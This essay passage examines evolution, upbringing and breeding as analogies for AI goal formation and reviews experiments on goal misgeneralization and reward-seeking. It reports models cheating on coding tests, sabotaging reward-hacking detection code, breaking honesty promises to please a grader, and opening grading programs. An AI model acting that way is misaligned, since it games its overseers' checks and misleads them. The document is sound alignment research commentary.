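Turner's claim is a reason not to assume that every model will seek reward, but it doesn't show that none will, or that a model will have the goal its developers wanted. Christiano adds that once an AI is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to do well in training, because doing well preserves its influence. Its high scores would then be little evidence of which motive it had.

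The comparison leaves out that AI developers choose the rewards. The brain's reward system is largely fixed, and people can find it rewarding to bully, cheat or lie, so parents have to work against some of these rewards. But developers can choose both a model's training data and the reward for each of its actions, as *One very crucial advantage* points out.

Children also start out with inborn social feelings that an AI may lack. Byrnes expects engineers to build something like the brain's main learning algorithm but mostly ignore the parts that calculate its rewards. They would write their own reward function, starting with whatever was easiest, and adjust it by trial and error. So even if most children grow up reasonably kind, that is weak evidence that such an AI would. A MIRI staff member, giving a personal view, also warns that many children learn to look obedient while an adult is watching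 and show their real values only after they leave home.

### Animal breeding as the comparison

Christiano calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for AI training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers the comparison with animal breeding. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully continued the breeding, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond today's. He calls this conclusion much more tentative than the one people draw from natural selection.

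In the same list, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, so someone can reject the contraception analogy and still be very worried about AI.

A 2026 essay on selective breeding argues that AI developers, like breeders, control the conditions of selection, because they choose the text for pretraining and design the tasks and rewards that follow. Its main evidence is dogs. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Seeing human faces also strongly raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and those that do are mostly ones that people bred for aggression.

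The essay also explains why it makes more sense to judge dogs by whether they behave as breeders hoped, and by that measure they have turned out fairly well. Judging them by whether they want to maximise their inclusive fitness is misleading, because nobody was trying to breed that desire into them.

AI developers have some advantages that breeders lack. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, as natural selection does. A dog's genome also contains no concept of an ideal companion, while a language model can describe one in detail. According to the essay, training should therefore work better than breeding. But the essay doesn't claim that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since the dog might love its owners and still replace them with artificial ones that played with it more.

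#### Traits that nobody selected against

The MIRI staff member quoted above replied that selection controls only the traits that affect who survives or breeds. Tigers are conspicuously orange to humans because the animals they hunt can't easily tell orange from green. Even breeders who know what they want get side effects, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs. An AI could have many more such hidden traits, because its developers don't start with something familiar, as breeders do.

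A critic answered that detailed feedback gives developers far more control than breeders have. No breeder could produce a dog that spoke perfect English. But the critic agreed that developers may not know which examples would lead to the behaviour they want.

#### Animals that gain new options

Another reply to the evidence from dogs is that breeders test animals in roughly the conditions in which they will live, and the animals don't gain vastly more options afterwards. A friendly dog can't lock its owner out of the house or take over the food supply. People did gain new options, including contraception, so the human case includes a change that is missing from animal breeding.

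Testing for this in advance is hard. One commenter imagines testing how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy, but the subject would never believe the test was real. Adding options gradually may not help either. In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI considers a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The general's good behaviour while he has too few soldiers for a coup is poor evidence of what he will do when he has enough.

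Christiano thinks researchers can do more in advance than this suggests. They can study whether AI systems behave well in order to deceive people, and they can keep training a system as it gets more intelligent, so training never has to work across one drastic jump in intelligence. But he agrees that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, so he doesn't think gradual progress removes the danger.

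New options are dangerous only if they would help the system achieve one of its goals. Soares argues that almost any goal would give an AI reasons to avoid being switched off. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that such arguments depend on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. The example of dogs can't settle this disagreement, because dogs have never been in a position to take over.

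### MacAskill's list and the dispute about it

Another approach is to drop the comparisons and list what developers can do. In his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, William MacAskill gives four things that they can do and evolution couldn't:

- observe an AI in a very wide range of environments, including ones chosen to bring out bad behaviour
- shape an individual mind in detail throughout its training
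- use interpretability tools to look inside it, at least partly
- train away any general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection rewards

MacAskill's more basic objection is that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would maximise their fitness in unfamiliar conditions, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He thinks the analogy is fine for giving a layperson the gist, or for making the point that a system may not do what it was trained for in new conditions, but is a bad guide to how hard alignment will be.

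Bensinger replies that the book doesn't argue that humans will fail just because evolution did. Like Gillen, he thinks evolution's role in the book is to show that the link between training and goals is complicated. Bensinger also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention evolution:

1. Training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives, which balance out in a way that leads to success in training.
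2. Today's AI systems show signs of strange and conflicting drives, even though companies try hard to make them behave normally.
3. Companies' fixes don't reach the causes. For example, a model may stay within its limits until a user switches to Portuguese.

This version is useful for an audience tired of the evolution comparison, and it makes clear that the second and third steps need evidence from AI. Bensinger agrees that developers have many tools that evolution lacked, but thinks those tools are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence.

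MacAskill answered that none of this shows that AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely. He asked how anyone can be so confident that current safety work, if it is useful but insufficient, will remain insufficient even with more time and help from AI systems. He still takes the danger seriously and has put the risk at between 1% and 10%.

Gillen's complaint that the list misses the book's first premise is fair. But the list is relevant to the book's final conclusion, because the likelihood of disaster depends on whether developers can fix problems. Neither evolution nor breeding can show how well interpretability tools work, or whether a fix that works in English will also work in Portuguese.

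### What each comparison captures and omits

A speaker who only wants to show that training can produce an unintended goal can use any of the three comparisons. For stronger claims, what each one leaves out matters more:

| Comparison | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and contraception | Capable agents knowingly pursue something other than what selection favoured, and new technology makes the difference visible | Developers choose the data and rewards, adjust the model directly, and can test and retrain it |
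| Learning over a lifetime | Rewards directly shape the mind that acts, and the learner needn't want the reward itself | Developers choose the rewards, and an AI may lack a child's inborn social feelings |
| Animal breeding | Someone has a goal in mind, controls the conditions and keeps selecting for it | Gradient descent adjusts a model directly, and an AI may understand its developers' aims and later gain vastly more options |

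## Checking the analogy against experiments on trained AI

Comparisons with evolution, upbringing and breeding can suggest what AI training might produce, but researchers can also train systems and observe the results. If AI training resembles human evolution, systems will learn proxies that look right in training, and will keep pursuing them at the expense of the training criterion once conditions change.

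Some game-playing agents fit this description closely. Language models fit it less well, because some of them seek approval from whatever scores their outputs, whereas people rarely pursue the corresponding thing, inclusive fitness.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The coin experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end, but the levels varied enough in other ways that the agent couldn't memorise a route. The researchers then tested the agent in levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent generally ignored the coin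 and skilfully made its way to the end of the level.

The agent can still pick up many coins because they often lie in its path. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may be only because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It is therefore more accurate to say that the agent ignored the coin than to say that it never got the coin.

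Small changes to the training made a large difference in some experiments. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the tests. Shah and colleagues found that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level. But an agent that always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze during training learned to go to that corner, and it kept relying on location until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large region.

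Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The rewards did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) later looked for general rules behind such preferences. They trained agents in more than 100 different ways, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and concluded that salient features play a leading part.

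In the experiment closest to the human story, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a game only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful, as a taste for sugar was when sugar was hard to find. In the tests, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

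These findings are all about behaviour. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as having the wrong goal if it acts capably but appears to be pursuing a different reward, whatever is going on inside it. They did test whether the CoinRun agent was better described as looking for the wall where the coin used to be or as moving right. They made a wall that it could walk through, reasoning that it should stop there if it was looking for the wall. It carried on to the right all 114 times that it reached one.

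The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. That part had learned "get to the wall", while another had learned "move right", so it is hard to say what goal the system as a whole had.

The experiments show that training can produce the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right, which is the first conclusion people draw from contraception. But the researchers deliberately put the coin in the same place each time, so the experiments don't show how often this happens by accident.

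### Habits that nobody rewarded

Language models can also acquire habits that merely accompany good answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*]

For a language model, *s* is how much of a trait an output has, *T* is the average of *s* over all the model's outputs, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes an output's probability. The covariance is positive if the outputs that become more common tend to have more of the trait. The last term covers changes in an output's own score for the trait, and it is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the text.

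Suppose a user suggests an answer to each question, and the developers reward only correct answers. One training step makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely:

| Answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 40% | 48% |
| Correct, disagrees with the user | 10% | 12% |
| Wrong, agrees with the user | 20% | 16% |
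| Wrong, disagrees with the user | 30% | 24% |

Agreement rises from 60% to 64%, although nobody rewarded it. The covariance gives the same 4-point increase: (0.4 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) − 0.6 = 0.04. If the user's suggestions had usually been wrong, agreement would have fallen.

Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The user's suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they asked 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked how far each suggestion pulled the model towards it. The covariances, added up over 100 training steps, closely matched the measured changes in sycophancy.

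This match is not very surprising, because the Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms and so holds for any process that makes some things more common and others less so. The experiment mainly shows that researchers can estimate the covariance well from samples. Researchers can't use the equation to predict which habits will accompany correct answers.

Soubki and colleagues illustrate hitchhiking with the male widowbird's long tail, but it is a poor example. In the 1982 experiment they cite, males mated more successfully after a researcher glued longer feathers to their tails, so tail length itself helped them mate. Sober's toy is a better example, because the green balls reached the bottom but their colour did not help them get there.

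The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to make actual forecasts. It starts with the model as it was before reinforcement learning and considers how common each behaviour already is, and how much better than average the answers containing it score. The behaviour's gain from each batch of training is proportional to

π × *Ā*

where π is the share of answers with the behaviour and *Ā* is their average advantage. With the same advantage, a behaviour in half of all answers therefore gains fifty times as fast as one in 1% of them. A rare behaviour spreads slowly at first, like the rare gene variant in the earlier calculation. The forecasts, which covered 318 training runs, were better than those based only on how common a behaviour was to begin with. They also accurately predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

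Sun, Conmy and Engels studied an open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* The model's safety-related values strengthened when it trained on example answers, then weakened when it trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. They could predict the changes in that later stage from the training data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would be perfect.

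Results like these count against the strongest version of the second conclusion, that nobody can predict what training will produce. Developers who can forecast changes from the data and the reward are in a better position than the aliens who had to guess at ice cream. But the forecasts cover how often a model does something in familiar kinds of tests, not what it would do with far greater abilities or options.

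Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let people test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. The evolution analogy is one of those arguments, and these measurements could eventually make it unnecessary among specialists.

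### Cheating that led to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned to cheat during training. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to make faulty tests accept code that didn't solve the problem. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme, choosing tasks that allowed such cheating. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

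The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious people in test scenarios and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

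*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models that learned to cheat, including a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo, also misbehaved in other ways. So the effect doesn't depend on Anthropic's models or training tasks.

One wouldn't expect this result from the contraception analogy, because using contraception doesn't make people generally untrustworthy. The effect of the permission is even more surprising, because the same cheating earned the same reward either way.

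A plausible explanation is that language models have learned from human text what kind of person cheats. Rewarding a model for forbidden cheating may strengthen other behavior typical of such a person, whereas permitted cheating is little evidence of anyone's character. Natural selection has no equivalent, since a gene variant spreads the same way regardless of what anyone has said about it.

The evidence is what the model did and what it wrote in its reasoning. Sabotage across a range of tests is more worrying than a single bad habit, but it doesn't establish that one lasting goal caused all of it.

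### Models that pursue the grader's approval

A model that cheats on tests might have learned some tricks that work, or it might be working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The second behavior would carry over to situations where the tricks are useless. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the difference.

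Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to please its grader act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how an AI had responded, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

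In earlier trials, the researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and given it documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership must support EU law, so later documents had to set two parties against each other. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

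They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run. One test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and completing its task. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents implied the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents implied the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
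| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same trend appeared in choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their preferences among users, the leadership and EU law changed much less.

The late version of o3 was already breaking the promise about as often before it trained on the invented documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then kept the promise nearly every time. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

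In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86.

These experiments are better evidence about goals than the coin experiment, because the researchers changed one belief and observed the effect. They still can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it for another reason, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

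The o3 training run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. The results also cover mostly coding tasks.

Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. One course project with a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to tell an audience that training makes AI systems care about reward.

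### Whether reward-seeking fits the analogy

Evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness, but people mostly don't care about it. If people were like the late version of o3, they would keep working out what would leave the most copies of their genes and change their behaviour whenever the answer changed. The closest human equivalents are the few men who devote themselves to fathering as many children as possible through sperm donation.

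By the definitions used here, a model that purely seeks reward is a case of outer misalignment, because the criterion it was trained on differs from what the developers wanted. It isn't a case of inner misalignment, because its goal is that criterion. The slogan "You don't get what you train for" is misleading for such a model, since its developers did get what they trained for.

Reward-seeking could still resemble the human case in two ways. First, a model might seek approval only to protect some other goal, which would differ from the training criterion, as in the original analogy. Second, a model that values approval for its own sake may eventually face situations where nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues point out that its target would then be undefined and nothing would tie its behaviour to what its developers intend. That is a distribution shift, though the criterion would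 have disappeared rather than stopped matching a proxy.

#### Why models might seek what people do not

The economist Lionel Page notes in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (2026) that working out how every action affects reproductive success would be absurdly demanding. Pleasing a grader is often much easier. A model may get its score within minutes rather than decades. In a coding task, it can often guess what the tests check, and some versions of o3 opened the grading program to find out. Language models also have a concept of a grader, whereas early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness. The reasons to expect proxies from evolution therefore apply less strongly to AI training when the criterion is easy to understand and quick to check.

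Imperfect grading also pushes models towards seeking reward. Suppose that 5% of training tasks have faulty tests, which reject honest solutions and accept a cheat. A model that always does the task properly averages 0.95, while one that does whatever passes the tests averages 1, so training will favour the second. If the developers repair all the tests, both models average 1 and training favours neither, so a model that already seeks reward can keep doing so.

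#### When more varied training may not help

Adding a few training levels with the coin in a different place helped the CoinRun agent a great deal. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the same remedy works for a reward-seeker. If developers add an example in which the grader rewards something different, a reward-seeker will work out what that is, do it, and receive full reward.

More variety in training might even make matters worse. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In that model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start. A habit such as moving right succeeds only in certain games, but working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all of them.

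A richer set of training examples can rule out some wrong goals, such as seeking red objects or the end of the level, but it may leave approval as the one thing that all the examples have in common. The usual evolutionary explanation, which treats richer examples as a way to rule out wrong goals, does not account for this.

None of this makes reward-seeking inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats it as one of a family of motives that would do as well as possible in training, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. It also mentions inoculation prompting, which can help an AI with good motives score nearly as well as one with those motives by narrowing the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that the technique can still have unwanted effects.

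A pupil who studies the examiner's preferences instead of the subject is a better analogy for reward-seeking than contraception is. The pupil does well as long as the exam measures what the school cares about. Contraception is still the better analogy for the agent that collected useless keys.

### Evidence that training can instil what developers want

Training also produces good behaviour that extends beyond the training examples. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations designed to bring out traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The conversations covered health, education, law and other fields, and many put the model under pressure or gave it competing incentives. The researchers then tested the model on more than 50 measures of alignment and beneficial behaviour. It did better on over 80% of them than a model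 trained with the same amount of computation but without these conversations.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using their own training data. The model improved in fields the training had not covered and became better at resisting prompts that tried to give it a harmful personality. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They suggest that their data may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

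If training taught only narrow proxies, good behaviour in health conversations would probably not carry over to unrelated tests. The result therefore supports critics who think that a language model's existing concepts make the intended goal easier to learn. In the Anthropic experiment, rewarding one kind of conduct also affected a much wider range of behaviour, but for the worse.

But these tests measure behaviour, and a capable reward-seeker might also do well if it recognised what was being tested. The belief-changing method could help, because a model that had really acquired honesty should stay honest after reading that its grader rewards something else.

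The same caution applies to written constitutions, which set out the character and principles developers want a model to have. Anthropic published one for its Claude models in May 2023, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and still uses a constitution in training. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* stresses that a constitution is an input to training, not a description of how the finished model behaves. Quoting a constitution shows what the developers intended, but only tests of the model can show how far they succeeded.

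Tests on Claude models suggest that writing down good intentions for a model doesn't prevent it from thinking about its grader. Højmark and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled. A model could be aware of a grader without wanting its approval, and could still be trying to do what its developers asked.

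## Finding out what audiences take from the analogy

Experiments on trained AI systems can show whether the analogy describes AI correctly, but not what people learn from hearing it. There is much less evidence on that, and most of it comes from reviewers, interviewers and online commenters who chose to respond, many of whom had followed arguments about AI for years. Their responses show how an explanation can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether another explanation would have worked better.

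### Readers of the 2025 book

Several readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* took the evolution analogy to be its main argument. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* calls it the book's "primary argument" that current alignment methods will fail. Gillen complained about this reading, because a reader who holds it may think that a flaw in the analogy refutes the whole book.

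Another reader, who had just finished the book, also raised the objection about missing concepts, asking online about what seemed an obvious gap. The reader argued that people took about 200,000 years to work out the idea of inclusive fitness, whereas a language model learns about human values in pretraining.

Someone replied that knowing about inclusive fitness doesn't stop anyone from wanting ice cream. The reader agreed, but had meant that if human brains had the concept built in, selection could easily have made people want fitness itself, and they would then have worked out what to eat.

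This reader understood the analogy well enough to raise one of the better objections to it, that training can make use of what the AI knows. The answer they got was to a more common objection, that the AI will know what we want. The two sound alike in conversation. Contraception is a good answer to the common objection, but answering this reader's objection requires evidence from AI systems. The reader had also picked up the idea that ice cream lowers people's reproductive fitness, for which there is little evidence.

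In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book for The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and thinks that companies trying to build superintelligence are gambling with humanity's future. But Piper was unsure both before and after reading the book whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep people alive. Training does produce some behaviour reliably, since a chatbot that gives strange answers to some questions will still say that 2 + 2 is 4 every time. Piper responds "I mean, maybe" to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a good outcome requires solving a much harder problem than that.

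Piper was most frustrated by two premises that the book relies on but barely defends. A better story about contraception would not have helped with either. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The second is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

### The complaint that no evidence could count against it

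Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are much harsher in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize and were answering critics who say its work will destroy the world. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares's main chapter on misalignment gives roughly 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 to a fictional AI called Mink, but presents almost no research on real systems.

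Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about current AI systems, not proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they think show "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things too, so the list fits human drives better than alien ones. They also compare suspicion of friendly chatbots to suspicion that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

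They replace the book's slogan with "You do get what you train for". Their example is that a person who grows up in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to agree. This is fair evidence that upbringing shapes values, but its influence has limits. Medieval Christian merchants grew up with such a rule, and some of them hid interest payments inside currency exchanges.

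The complaint about missing experiments is weaker now than it was in 2025, because the later experiments that changed what versions of o3 believed about their grader are the kind of test Barnett and colleagues wanted.

One commenter under the essay defended Yudkowsky and Soares by arguing that some problems may not appear until models are more capable, just as "humans stopped being kid-maxxers at high capability". This implies that people once tried to have as many children as possible and stopped when they became clever enough. Sotala's account of the biology should prevent that misunderstanding. Readers can evidently accept the conclusion about AI and still misunderstand the human example.

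### Hosts who pressed the point

In the Clearer Thinking episode, even Spencer Greenberg, a well-prepared and friendly interviewer, strayed from the analogy. He restated it with survival as what evolution optimised for. Soares answered "That's right" and went on to talk about reproduction, without pointing out the difference. Later, Greenberg brought up game-playing AIs that find absurd ways to score, such as going in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. Those are examples of outer misalignment, which the contraception analogy can't illustrate.

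Soares responded by separating two problems. Developers have to choose a direction that would still be acceptable if an AI pursued it to an extreme, and they have to get the AI to pursue it at all. He thought chatbots mostly suffer from the second problem, but conceded that the line is blurry. Suppose a chatbot learns from users' ratings, and none of those users is vulnerable to delusions. The ratings would fit both "help people" and "flatter people", so one could blame either the ratings or what the chatbot learned from them. Even a good explanation of the two problems will leave some real cases hard to classify.

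When Greenberg asked why better-behaved models shouldn't give people hope, Soares concluded from his two theories about early humans that good behaviour "is not evidence either way". He then counted the models' occasional strange behaviour as some evidence that they have drives nobody asked for. These two claims are not entirely consistent.

Suppose that a test reveals strange behaviour 10% of the time if a model has unintended drives and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A strange result then favours unintended drives by two to one. But an ordinary result has a probability of 90% in the first case and 95% in the second, so it must slightly favour the more hopeful view. One ordinary result hardly matters. A hundred independent ones in a row would favour the hopeful view by more than 200 to one:

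(0.95 ÷ 0.90)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 223

Soares could fairly reply that hundreds of similar tests aren't independent, and that none of them resembles the situation he worries about, in which an AI has far more options. That is a stronger answer than saying good behaviour is no evidence. If listeners hear only that bad behaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour is irrelevant, they will reasonably suspect, as Barnett and colleagues do, that nothing could refute it. A speaker can avoid this by naming a result that would be reassuring, such as a model staying honest after reading that its grader prefers lies.

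Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, put a similar case to Yudkowsky in an October 2025 interview. According to people who discussed it online, Klein argued that developers can already get AI systems to do roughly what they want most of the time, and that gradual feedback might get them much further. Several thought Yudkowsky never properly answered this. One said that a friend, a fan of Klein's, got lost and complained that Yudkowsky kept using analogies with no obvious connection to the question. Another listener thought the interview was close to the ideal Yudkowsky interview for newcomers.

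One listener, who found the evolution analogy persuasive after years of thinking in terms of evolution, guessed that others didn't because most people learn about evolution once and rarely use it. Another thought that Yudkowsky did better in longer interviews, where he had time to find out what the host wasn't following and choose an analogy to suit. Robert Wright, who has written popular books on evolutionary psychology, spent nearly 12 minutes discussing "Yudkowsky's key Darwinian metaphor" with the AI safety campaigner Liron Shapira in an episode of the NonZero Newsletter (2025) podcast.

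These comments mix reactions to the analogy with reactions to Yudkowsky's manner. Many came from people already worried about AI, and their claims about what the public understood are guesses.

Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, has the same impression of how people think about evolution, though he is writing about minds in general. He says many people treat evolution as an interesting fact about their distant ancestors. They accept that a blind process with no end goals produced humans, then talk as if some parts of human thought must have come from somewhere else. If Masley is right, the analogy's first step is harder than it looks, because a listener who agrees that humans evolved may never have thought of their own desires as things that spread because of their effects.

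### Objections to the biology and the wording

Some people stop listening when they hear that evolution "wanted" something. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution "is not a person, and it does not have goals". It adds that most people who use the analogy seem to realise this, and so ask the reader to imagine that evolution has a goal. It also argues that in 2005 very broad analogies may have been a reasonable basis for guesses about AI, but that people now have much more direct evidence about how trained systems behave.

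Only the second objection is about AI. The causal wording easily deals with the first, so speakers needn't lose listeners over it. But the habit of describing evolution as a designer is hard to break. On one blog, a commenter patiently explaining why an AI might not care what its creators want told the other person that evolution had designed them for a single purpose. The explanation was otherwise good, and even mentioned the rare exceptions, such as men who donate sperm on a huge scale.

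In September 2026, the biologist PZ Myers came across an online conversation between AI advocates and complained in Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (2026) that they were using the language of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". This is one biologist's reaction to one conversation, so it isn't a judgment on the contraception analogy. But any educated audience is likely to include biologists, and they are best placed to tell everyone else that the speaker has got the science wrong.

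### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker fully accepts the human half of the analogy, and he helped to popularise it in *How the Mind Works*. He is also one of the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe, so a person can understand the human half well without worrying about AI.

In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and called most of the catastrophe scenarios preposterous. In October, Alexander answered his arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and in November Pinker replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

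Alexander first answers Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others. He replies that each generation of models has plainly been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a convincing reason to expect this to stop at the human level. A person could take either side and still accept that training can produce unintended goals.

Evolution came up more directly in an earlier debate between Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that Pinker hadn't understood the other side's argument. Maarten Boudry shares Pinker's concern and warns in *What Does AI Want?* that people risk projecting their outlook as evolved creatures onto digital systems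 that don't exist yet.

The contraception analogy doesn't require an AI to have an animal's drives, but listeners could easily assume that an AI will have them if a talk moves quickly from sex and status to the desires of machines. It would help to say early on that the AI's goals need not resemble ours.

Some people object to saying that an AI wants anything. In the humorous piece *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) awards points to both men in Rand's voice. Robbins's Rand grants that a machine might have goals beyond what its builders intended, but says that a machine "wants nothing". Speakers will hear the same objection from people who mean it seriously. They can make the point without the word "want" by describing the agent that walked past the coin to the end of the level.

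### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the contraception analogy helps people understand AI, or which wording works best. The reviews and interviews can't answer these questions, because nobody knows what the same people would have thought after hearing something else. Research on related questions suggests what a test should measure.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks were alone enough to make people more concerned about catastrophe, and they did not reduce concern about immediate harms. The headlines didn't explain how a system might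 acquire a goal, and the experiments measured concern rather than understanding.

Vael Gates and Collin Burns (2022) asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate introductions to AI safety. They tended to prefer technical pieces written by and for machine learning researchers to more philosophical ones. That preference is consistent with the face the optimist made in Davis's dialogue, but we can't infer much about a general audience from 28 specialists.

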